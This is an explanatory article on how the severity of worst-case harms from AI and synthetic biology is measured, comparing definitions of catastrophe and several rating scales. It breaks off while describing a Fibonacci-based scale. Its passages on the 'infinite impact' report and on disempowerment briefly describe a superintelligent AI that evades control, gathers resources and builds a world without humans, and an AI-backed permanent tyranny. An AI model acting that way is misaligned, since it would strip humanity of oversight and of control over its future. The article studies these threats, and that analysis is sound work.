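# How severe the worst plausible harms from AI and synthetic biology could be, and how severity scales rate them

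## What severity measures, and what counts as a worst plausible case

People expect large benefits from artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design or rebuilding of living organisms, usually by writing new DNA), but at the extreme, these technologies could cause harm on a world scale. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers try to rate how bad that harm could get, often by comparing it with nuclear war and climate change, which scientists have studied for far longer. These ratings measure severity, which is how much harm an event does if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Published ratings differ widely, partly because raters disagree about facts, such as how far a deliberately modified pathogen could spread before anyone contained it. Raters also count different things or use the word "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm.

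### Severity, likelihood and risk

Risk, in the usual technical sense, is probability multiplied by magnitude. *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) starts from this formula. In a hypothetical example, event A has a 1 in 10 chance of happening this decade and would kill 100,000 people, while event B has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill 1 billion. Both have 10,000 expected deaths, so they carry the same risk, although B is ten thousand times as severe. If new safeguards made B ten times less likely, its risk would fall to 1,000 expected deaths, but its severity would stay at 1 billion deaths.

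A severity rating should therefore not drop because the event seems far-fetched. This mistake is easy to make, partly because sources define "severity" differently. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) include probability in a risk's "severity", along with the number of people affected and how badly they suffer. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calls that combination "seriousness" and uses "severity" for how badly the affected population fares, which he plots against scope. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk, with separate estimates of how likely the threats are and what their consequences would be.

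Severity also depends on the world an event strikes. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of criticism, borrowed from disaster science, that splits risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Bostrom and Cirkovic make much the same point with earthquakes, which would do little damage if everyone lived in tents. An estimated death toll for a pandemic likewise depends on assumptions about vaccines, hospitals and food supply, so two analysts who agree on everything about a pathogen can still publish very different tolls.

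### What to count

Deaths are the most common unit. They allow comparison across very different hazards, but they leave out injury, hunger, lost freedom and other harms to survivors. Monetary loss counts damage to property and trade, so it gives more weight to places where property is expensive. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept either unit. They count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion. Both pairs imply an exchange rate of $1 million per death. A banking collapse that cost $12 trillion and killed nobody directly would therefore pass the upper threshold, while a famine that killed 8 million subsistence farmers and destroyed little property would fall short of it, even though the famine is worse when measured by deaths.

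Disasters also rank differently by death toll than by the share of humanity killed. A disaster that killed 60 million people today would exceed the toll of the 1918 influenza, commonly estimated at 50 million, but it would kill about 0.7% of humanity, compared with 2.8% in 1918. Measuring deaths as a share of humanity can also hide the near-destruction of particular societies. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

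Measuring an event's duration requires deciding when it ends. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of COVID-19, which, besides causing deaths, may have educational, economic and cultural after-effects lasting years. She thinks it is at least arguable that any judgement of the pandemic's scale should include these effects. A rater who includes them will get a larger figure than one who stops counting at the last wave of infections.

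Considering reversibility as well as deaths can change how outcomes rank. Among the worst outcomes Greaves lists is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Such a regime could, in principle, come to power with few deaths. A war that killed 300 million people, but from which the survivors recovered within a century, would rank above it on deaths but below it on lasting damage. Severity is also harder to rate when a harm prevents people from being born. Greaves gives the case of climate change so extreme that it permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing human extinction any closer. Much of the loss would be lives that never begin. Philosophers dispute how much weight such lives deserve, and hence whether extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths.

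### Global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is serious harm on a world scale, but there is no agreement on how serious the harm must be. Bostrom and Cirkovic count events that kill at least 10 million people, which includes the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and both world wars. They deliberately don't specify whether events that kill between 10,000 and 10 million people count.

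Forecasters use a much higher threshold. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction, assessed threats to humanity. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that is some 830 million deaths, more than eighty times the 2008 threshold. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), is about a fall in population within some five-year span. World population grows by roughly 70 million a year, so a disaster spread evenly over five years would have to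 kill well over 10% of people before the total fell by 10%, unless births collapsed too.

The same percentage can also mean something much milder. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes catastrophic risks as ones that *affect* about 10% of the global population, with eventual recovery still possible. Its examples for AI include mass unemployment and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which has to kill anyone. Two raters could therefore both write "10% of humanity" for outcomes that differ by hundreds of millions of deaths.

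Congress set no numerical threshold when it defined global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code. The term covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A related definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", also includes threats that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Officials therefore have wide discretion and can't tell from the wording whether a particular death toll qualifies.

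### Existential catastrophe

Under the same Act, existential risk means the potential for human extinction and nothing else. Academic usage is mostly wider. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. He divides the possibilities into four classes:

- human extinction
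- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible)
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches that maturity in an irremediably bad form
- subsequent ruination, in which good prospects at maturity later go to waste for ever

Greaves explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. Our descendants evolving into another species or moving to other planets need not mean that anything has gone wrong. The definition also leaves out cases that analysts fear about as much as extinction, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

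One problem with the wider definition is that nobody can tell at the time whether a harm is permanent. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after an AI-assisted dictatorship has taken over the world. The regime looks permanent, but the observer cannot know whether it will fall in thirty years. She leans towards a definition by expected value, on which an event qualifies if it destroys most of what humanity could reasonably have expected from its future, even if things later turn out better. People could then apply the label without waiting to see how the future turns out, but what seemed to be purely a measure of harm would also depend on an estimate of probability.

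Another drawback is that the definition depends on a view of what humanity ought to become. *Democratising Risk*, a critical book chapter, objects that the most popular definitions are still Bostrom's original "techno-utopian" ones or close variants. The objection is strong in borderline cases. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes a world in which progress levels off permanently somewhat above today's standard, and many people would not call that a catastrophe at all. The objection is much weaker for a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny, which people of almost any outlook would consider terrible.

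The choice of definition matters a good deal for AI. Bostrom classes disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies, and so do Grey and Segerie. Under the American statute, it would be a global catastrophe at most.

### Past disasters as a yardstick

Large death tolls are hard to picture, so the table gives the range of estimates for four past events as a comparison. The figures for the 1918 influenza come from ÓhÉigeartaigh. The others are commonly cited totals, and their shares are those totals divided by the approximate world population at the time.

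| Event | Deaths, low to high | World population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 7 million to over 20 million | 7.8 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 1918 influenza | 17.4 million to 100 million | 1.8 billion | 1% to 5% |
| Second World War | 50 million to 85 million | 2.3 billion | 2% to 4% |
| Black Death | 25 million (Europe alone) to 200 million | 450 million | 6% to 44% |

Governments reported roughly 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization. The WHO estimates that there were about 15 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some models that run to later dates exceed 20 million. The pandemic therefore passes the 10 million threshold by excess deaths but not by reported deaths. Jehn and colleagues describe it as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which suggests they think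 it fell short of being one.

The Black Death figures are the weakest. Grey and Segerie put the deaths at a third of Europe's population, or about 25 million people if the continent held 75 million. *The Extinction Tournament* puts the toll at about 20% of humanity, which would be some 90 million. The figure of 200 million would mean more than two in five people on Earth died, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller fall shown in reconstructions of medieval population. Older and more remote disasters also tend to be missing from the record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an archived statistical post, finds that catastrophes seem to become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and attributes this to reporting bias, since even famines show the pattern.

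To carry an old disaster over to the present, divide its deaths by the population of the time and multiply by today's. For the 1918 influenza at the common estimate:

50 million ÷ 1.8 billion = 0.028, or about 2.8%

2.8% of 8.3 billion ≈ 230 million people

This conversion adjusts only for scale. It doesn't predict what the same virus would do now, when antibiotics can treat secondary infections but air travel is fast. The forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity is about three and a half times the share killed in 1918. *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would meet it. By its figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Bostrom observes that the 1918 influenza, the world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population over the past century.

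### Plausible, conceivable and reasonable worst cases

Past events cannot show the most harm a new technology could do, so raters have to reason about events that have never happened. The worst *plausible* case is the most harmful outcome for which someone can state a causal path that known facts do not rule out. The worst *conceivable* case only has to be free of contradiction, and for almost any hazard it ends in extinction, so it is useless for comparing hazards.

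Extinction by natural pandemic alone, for example, is conceivable, but on present evidence it is not the worst plausible case. The disease would have to reach nearly all humans and kill or sterilise almost all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that sets out how a natural disease could do so. He does find it plausible that a pandemic could contribute to extinction when combined with other disasters.

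Planners use a "reasonable worst case", which is usually milder than the worst plausible case. The UK government builds its National Risk Register around such scenarios, which are bad enough to test preparations but leave out highly unlikely variations. Hospitals can use a pandemic scenario with several hundred thousand British deaths to decide what to prepare for, but that figure is not an official upper limit.

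Known facts change. Researchers once thought that the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago, and *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* still lists it with a 97% fall in population. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that more recent evidence makes this unlikely. An analysis can also understate a risk. Bostrom argues that when an analysis finds a disaster extremely improbable, the chance that it contains a hidden flaw may be larger than the probability it gives. Bostrom and Cirkovic kept particle-collider accidents in their book for a similar reason, although they thought the true risk was probably zero. Taken far enough, this argument would make every conceivable disaster count as plausible. Requiring a stated causal path prevents that, because general doubt about experts does not supply one.

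Someone still has to judge whether a path is plausible. For asteroid impacts, crater records and telescope surveys firmly support that judgement. For a biological attack or a lasting world tyranny, Bostrom and Cirkovic concede, analysts must rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. The American statute assigns the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency, who coordinate with more than a dozen other departments and agencies and draw on expert estimates. The choice of experts can make a large difference. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another about existential threats, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

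## Scales that reach as far as human extinction

Most severity scales cover a single kind of hazard. Hurricane categories run from 1 to 5 by wind speed, and the Volcanic Explosivity Index runs from 0 to 8 by the amount of material an eruption throws out. People can't use either scale to compare a hurricane with a pandemic or with an AI system that they can no longer switch off. A few researchers have therefore built scales for threats of any kind, with human extinction at or near the top. Three of these, published between 2002 and 2018, cover AI and engineered biology as well as nuclear war and climate change. The latest of the three combines severity and likelihood in one rating, so a reader who only wants to know how bad the harm could be has to separate the two.

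### Scope and severity on separate axes

The earliest is a grid in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). One axis is scope, the size of the group of people at risk. The other is intensity, meaning how badly the event would affect each person in that group. Three levels of scope and two of intensity give six cells, which Bostrom fills with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
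| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom treats probability as an optional third dimension, so a rater places an event on the grid by its severity alone.

By his 2013 revision, Bostrom had renamed intensity "severity" and added levels to both axes. Scope runs from personal, local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. The new wording covers a loss of control over AI in which people survive under permanently worse conditions, whereas "terminal" had suggested that everybody must die.

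The grid doesn't distinguish between the worst cases of different threats. Bostrom counted a badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered biological agent, nuclear war and runaway global warming among the possible causes of an existential catastrophe. At their worst, all four would fall in the same cell. This is an example of saturation, which happens when a scale's top level is open-ended and very different harms get the same rating.

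The lower cells are also wide, so a massacre of 10,000 people and one of 5 million would both count as local and crushing. The grid also provides no way to weigh severity against scope. Genocide is clearly worse than a recession in the same country, because it is more severe and no narrower in scope. But the grid gives no way to rank genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, which is milder but affects far more people. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would be crushing for the dead and endurable for many of the survivors, so its place on the grid depends on whom the rater counts as affected.

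In *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres criticises the version of the grid that Bostrom and Cirkovic published in 2008. The grid's scope axis goes from personal to local to global to trans-generational, and Torres points out that the first three categories describe an effect's reach in space while the last describes its reach in time. A reactor accident that made one district uninhabitable for centuries would be both local and trans-generational, but a rater would have to pick one. The 2013 version has the same problem.

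Researchers still use the grid, mostly to define terms. Bostrom and Cirkovic, for example, used theirs to distinguish global catastrophic risks, which fill four cells, from existential risks, which fill only the cell in the top corner.

### Infinite impact

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a Global Challenges Foundation report written mainly by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, draws partly on Bostrom's categories. It proposes a category of risks with a potentially "infinite impact", meaning that either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. One level down is the "infinite impact threshold", which an event reaches if it could set off a chain of events that leads first to a collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. The report defines a collapse of civilisation as a drastic fall in population and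 in political, economic and social complexity, worldwide and for an extended time.

Pamlin and Armstrong complain that respondents to the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey rate impact from 1 to 4 and have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean. Their own definitions are clearer, but they are inconsistent about how badly two billion people must be harmed for an event to count. They explain leaving out tsunamis and chemical pollution with a criterion of two billion people "negatively affected". For ecological collapse the criterion is two billion people suffering, and for pandemics they write of one that could kill two billion or more. COVID-19 would meet the first criterion but not the last, because it negatively affected well over two billion people but killed only about a hundredth of that number, even by the higher estimates.

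Pamlin and Armstrong use "infinite" to mean that the usual way of putting a price on harm breaks down when nobody would be left to pay or be paid. They do not mean it mathematically, and they concede that nothing in reality can be infinite. As an example, they take a calculation by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. At $50,000 a life, the deaths of six billion people would cost $300 trillion. Posner doubled this to $600 trillion to cover all future generations, but acknowledged that if future lives were not discounted, the benefit of preventing such a disaster would often approach infinity. The result therefore depends mostly on how far the analyst discounts future lives, and very little on the disaster.

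Calling an impact infinite also rules out further comparison. A collapse that left 500 million people in permanent misery would get the same rating as extinction, and so would one that left 5,000 people in that state. Harms below the threshold get no rating.

Pamlin and Armstrong say that none of the twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that "some cannot do so physically", although the category's name suggests that each could end humanity. They usually describe a path in which civilisation collapses first. Severe climate change, for example, could bring famine and mass migration, which could lead to global conflict and perhaps to the collapse of civilisation. Extinction might follow if the remaining groups of people then met another shock, such as a pandemic. The severity of the final outcome depends heavily on what happens after the initial disaster, including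 whether survivors preserve technical knowledge and can industrialise again without easily reached coal and oil. For most of the twelve risks, judging the worst case therefore depends largely on judging the prospects for recovery, and only partly on judging the hazard itself.

Pamlin and Armstrong chose their risks partly by counting mentions in earlier surveys of global threats. Climate change appeared in 21 surveys and nuclear war in 18, compared with 13 for genetic engineering and 11 for AI. The list is not a ranking of the most severe events imaginable. They left out nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them, even though they think humanity would be unlikely to survive one.

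For most of the twelve risks, they give one probability for reaching the threshold and another for an infinite impact. Both cover the next 100 years, or 200 years for climate change. The last column of the table shows the second probability divided by the first, assuming that every infinite impact passes through the threshold.

| Threat | Reaches threshold | Infinite impact | Threshold events that become infinite |
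|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | Nearly all |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |

The first two columns show likelihood. The last column is closer to a measure of severity, because it gives the chance of the worst outcome once a disaster of a certain size has happened. That chance is ten times higher for synthetic biology than for nuclear war, even though nuclear war is five times more likely to cause a disaster of that size.

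These figures can't support strong conclusions. In their executive summary, Pamlin and Armstrong call them "placeholder estimates", to be improved later with more formal methods. For nuclear war, they think the chance of an infinite impact depends so much on whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter that it "can be estimated only once a war has already started". The figures for the two kinds of pandemic are also hard to reconcile. They give a natural pandemic a very low chance of having an infinite impact because it would leave infrastructure and ecosystems intact, helping survivors recover. An engineered pandemic that infected only humans would also leave both intact. A figure 500 times higher would be justified only if such a pandemic were far deadlier, or if synthetic biology threatened the ecosystems on which people depend. The report does mention the threat to ecosystems.

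AI gets the same range in both columns because Pamlin and Armstrong treat it as close to all or nothing. They write that most experts assume an AI capable of getting past the threshold could probably go all the way to an infinite impact. They reason that an extremely intelligent system would be hard to control, would gather resources whatever its goals were, and would build a world without humans if those goals did not include human survival. This argument does not cover a less capable AI that helped to start a war or brought down a power grid, so the identical ranges are not evidence that moderate AI disasters are rare. Pamlin and Armstrong also describe the estimates as guesses and warn that the only ones available came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI".

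Political harms are hard to place on the scale. Pamlin and Armstrong list bad global governance, which ranges from failing to relieve absolute poverty to a worldwide totalitarian state, but give no probability for it. In the executive summary, they admit it is not obvious how to rank such outcomes against billions of deaths. Anyone who thinks the worst plausible result of AI is disempowerment without mass death faces the same problem.

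"Infinite impact" does not seem to have caught on as a rating. Pamlin and Armstrong hoped actuaries would take an interest in such risks. British actuaries have since published a scale, Planetary Solvency, but its bands use death tolls and economic losses.

### A colour scale modelled on asteroid warnings

*Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) is the most direct attempt to rate different threats on one scale. Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel proposed the Torino scale in the 1990s. It has eleven levels, from 0 to 10, grouped into five colours from white to red. An asteroid's level depends on both its impact energy and its probability of hitting the Earth, so a large object that is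 unlikely to hit can get the same level as a smaller one that is more likely to.

An asteroid's Torino rating can change a great deal while the severity of the possible impact stays the same. In December 2004, astronomers raised the asteroid Apophis to level 4, the highest they had given any object. They later lowered it to 0 because better observations of its orbit ruled out the predicted impact. Apophis was still several hundred metres wide, and a collision would have been just as destructive.

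Turchin and Denkenberger extended this mixture to threats of every kind. They use six colours, each standing for a range of probabilities that the threat will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Each colour also corresponds to a level of preventive effort, which they took from Tonn and Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Effort called for | Threats given this colour |
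|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Global warming, natural pandemic, supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Synthetic biology, full-scale nuclear war, nanotechnology, a global food shortfall |
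| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict controls on the economy | AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on a war footing | None at the time |

The bands are wide because experts can rarely estimate the probability of such events to better than a factor of ten or a hundred. Each colour also applies to a whole class of threat, so green in this table covers every asteroid, known or unknown, whereas a Torino rating covers only one.

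Extinction is the reference point because Turchin and Denkenberger think it can be defined clearly. They find "loss of potential", which is part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, too arbitrary to measure. They still want to rate smaller disasters, so they add a matrix with one axis for probability and another for the size of the catastrophe. Size has five levels:

- a global catastrophe with more than 1 billion victims
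- a collapse of civilisation that leaves a small group of survivors
- human extinction
- the destruction of all life on Earth
- the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe

To connect the smaller disasters with extinction, they suggest that any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of leading to human extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They do not spell out how to combine these figures with the matrix, but simple multiplication gives most of their colours:

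| Threat | Probability in the matrix | Size in the matrix | Chance of going on to extinction | Product | Colour given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1–10% | All life on Earth | 100% | 1–10% | Red |
| Synthetic biology | 1–10% | Human extinction | 100% | 1–10% | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 1–10% | Collapse of civilisation | 10% | 0.1–1% | Orange |
| Global warming | 0.1–1% | Global catastrophe | 1% | 0.001–0.01% | Yellow |

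Synthetic biology and nuclear war thus share a colour even though Turchin and Denkenberger put them at different sizes. They put supervolcanoes and asteroids at the same size as nuclear war, the collapse of civilisation, but both are less likely, so one is yellow and the other green. The swelling of the Sun will destroy all life on Earth, but it is white because it is billions of years away. For a rater interested only in severity, the size column is a better guide than the colours. AI comes first in that column, followed by synthetic biology, nuclear war and global warming.

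AI is the only one of the four that Turchin and Denkenberger do not colour by multiplication alone, which would make it orange, since 1–10% lies inside the orange band. They make it red. They allow experts to adjust a colour for other aspects of a threat, and several of these could apply to AI. They place AI above extinction in size, because an "intelligence explosion wave" spreading from Earth could prevent other civilisations from arising. They also say that experts could agree on red because the probability is so hard to estimate. They do not say how much each consideration counted, so readers cannot tell how much of the red rating reflects severity. They add that AI would be purple if people could be sure that it would arrive within a century and probably turn out badly, so the colour again depends on confidence as well as harm.

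Synthetic biology's rating also reflects timing, which affects how urgent the threat is but not how deadly a pandemic would be. Turchin and Denkenberger raised their estimate because they thought the capacity for a catastrophic engineered pandemic could arrive within ten to thirty years, before the dangers of nanotechnology and AI had time to develop.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin and Denkenberger explain that where nobody knows a threat's probability, as with AI, its colour should be based on the level of prevention required. This allows the scale to be used without a probability, but makes it circular for the threats where it matters most. Policymakers are supposed to learn from the colour how much effort a threat deserves, but someone has to decide that before choosing the colour.

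Where the colours do follow from arithmetic, they are sensitive to the assumed chance that a disaster leads to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the atmospheric scientist Luke Oman, who estimated that a nuclear winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With Oman's estimate in place of their 10%, the product for nuclear war falls to between 0.00001% and 0.001%, and the colour changes from orange to green. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Oman was asked about one scenario, while the 10% also allows for a slow decline after civilisation has collapsed, from causes such as exhausted fuel deposits or a new endemic disease. But a reader who sees only the colour can't tell that it depends on this choice.

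The yellow rating for climate change applies to a scenario in which heat, crop failure, migration and the resulting conflicts kill 1 billion people. Turchin and Denkenberger give this scenario a probability of roughly 1%. When a reader of the forum post objected that some sort of warming was very likely to cause problems this century, someone replied that a global catastrophe should be more like a one-time event, since otherwise cancer would count as one too. The rating therefore largely excludes deaths that build up gradually over decades, which could be a large part of the harm from climate change.

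Astronomers now use the Torino scale to communicate with the public, but the scale that imitates it has had no comparable success. A comment in a 2023 online discussion about improving national risk assessments linked to the forum post, but no government appears to have adopted the colours.

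## Scales and legal thresholds made for AI harm

The smallest event on Turchin and Denkenberger's size scale has more than a billion victims, so the scale can't be used to classify an AI-assisted fraud or a power cut caused by faulty software. AI researchers have made finer scales, with numerical limits for deaths and financial losses. Legislators and AI companies have also set thresholds for the harms a developer must plan for. Many of these sources use the word "catastrophic", but it can mean 50 deaths in one and 500 million in another.

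### A scale for sorting incidents

The most widely used categories of AI harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) explains how to identify and describe the harms in an incident report, but leaves severity to future versions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added a severity scale with ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms.

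Mylius used a language model to rate the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, so that a person wouldn't have to read each one. The model first summarises a report and lists the harms. It then rates their severity from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of the model's ratings were one or two levels away from a human's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses an expanded version of this system with 13 categories. The tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

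Mylius doesn't claim that the same level is equally bad across categories. A level 4 privacy breach is worse than a level 3 privacy breach, but it need not be as bad as a level 4 loss of life. Ranking harms within each category is enough for sorting incident reports, but not for comparing threats that do different kinds of harm.

### The five-level survey rubric

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the scale for that purpose in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 AI risks, and each of the 272 participants rated only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

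Saeri and colleagues adapted their rubric from CSET and Mylius. The table shows four of its ten categories, with some of the wording shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
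| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

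"Casualties" at level 3 presumably means deaths, since level 2 already covers severe injuries.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A cyberattack that killed three people and cost $200 billion would be at level 5, although its death toll alone would put it at level 3. The rule is simple and prevents a very bad harm from being averaged with milder ones. But it only works if each level is roughly as severe in one category as in another, which Mylius had expressly declined to claim.

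Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples defining each severity level might not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also note that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Two experts could each give a risk a 20% chance of reaching level 5, one thinking of a financial crash and the other of a million deaths, and their answers would look the same in the results.

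The thresholds for deaths and money do not stay in proportion across the levels. Level 3 starts at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate one death with $1 million. Level 5, the top level, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. Keeping the earlier ratio would have required a threshold of $1 trillion. A harm can therefore reach the top level much more easily through financial loss than through deaths.

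Six experts tried out a draft in which level 5 began at $10 billion, and they thought this was too low, partly because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The property damage column has the same gap. An event that cost $50 billion and killed 200 people would still be rated level 4 because of the deaths, but a rater would have to round a purely financial loss of that size up or down. Saeri and colleagues considered adding a sixth level but decided that it would make the survey more demanding without improving the measurements enough to justify this.

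The larger problem is that the rubric distinguishes a serious AI accident from a trivial one but doesn't rank civilisation-scale threats, which all fall in Level 5. That level covers everything from just over a million deaths to the loss of all 8.3 billion people alive, a range of more than 8,000 to 1 that includes both COVID-19 and human extinction. Events with far fewer deaths can also reach Level 5 if they do enough financial damage. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did about $125 billion of damage, and a cyberattack with the same deaths and damage would get the same rating as human extinction.

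None of the ten categories directly covers harm to animals or AI systems. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and experts were instructed to rate it by adapting the category for human and civil rights. They found this hard, and Saeri and colleagues caution against taking the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

### Why level numbers should not be averaged

The study also reports a single score for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5:

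0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

MIT FutureTech calls the result "expected severity". It reflects probability as well as severity, but it is a poor measure of expected harm. The calculation treats the step from minor to more serious injuries (level 1 to level 2) as equal to the step from a minimum of 100 deaths to a minimum of over a million (level 4 to level 5).

Suppose that one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and that another has an even chance of causing harm at level 1 or level 5. Both average 3:

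1.0 × 3 = 3

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) = 3

If deaths determine the levels, the first risk kills between 1 and 99 people, and the second has at least 500,000 expected deaths, more than 5,000 times as many.

Averaging severity levels can also put risks in the wrong order. A risk certain to kill 100 people would score 4. A risk with a 70% chance of level 1 and a 30% chance of level 5 would score only 2.2, even though its expected death toll is at least 300,000.

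In MIT FutureTech's own example, the average score barely reflects how much deadlier the top level is than the others. If each level is counted at its minimum number of deaths, the 5% chance of level 5 contributes 50,000 expected deaths, and all the other levels together contribute about 15. Moving another five percentage points from level 2 to level 5 would double the expected deaths but raise the score only from 2.55 to 2.70. In the study's results, the five highest-scoring risks all average between 3.44 and 3.49, and differences that small are almost no help in identifying which risk has the worst extreme outcome.

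No choice of level numbers would fix this completely, because level 5 has no upper limit on deaths short of the whole population. A rater who needs an average should first replace each level with an estimated number of deaths and state the number used for level 5. Saeri and colleagues also publish the full distribution for each risk and the separate probability of level 5. Both are more useful than the average to a reader interested in extreme harm, although the probability of level 5 still measures likelihood rather than severity.

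### Six levels, from one death to 500 million

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale that distinguishes between harms up to a higher severity. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. Because AI has little accident history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose broad bands instead of precise figures. They call the severity bands Harm Severity Levels (HSLs).

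The limits come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at the eighth number, 21, and multiply by the next number in the sequence at each step:

HSL(n) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Each rounded product is the upper end of one level and the start of the next. The last column of the table shows the damage threshold divided by the death threshold.

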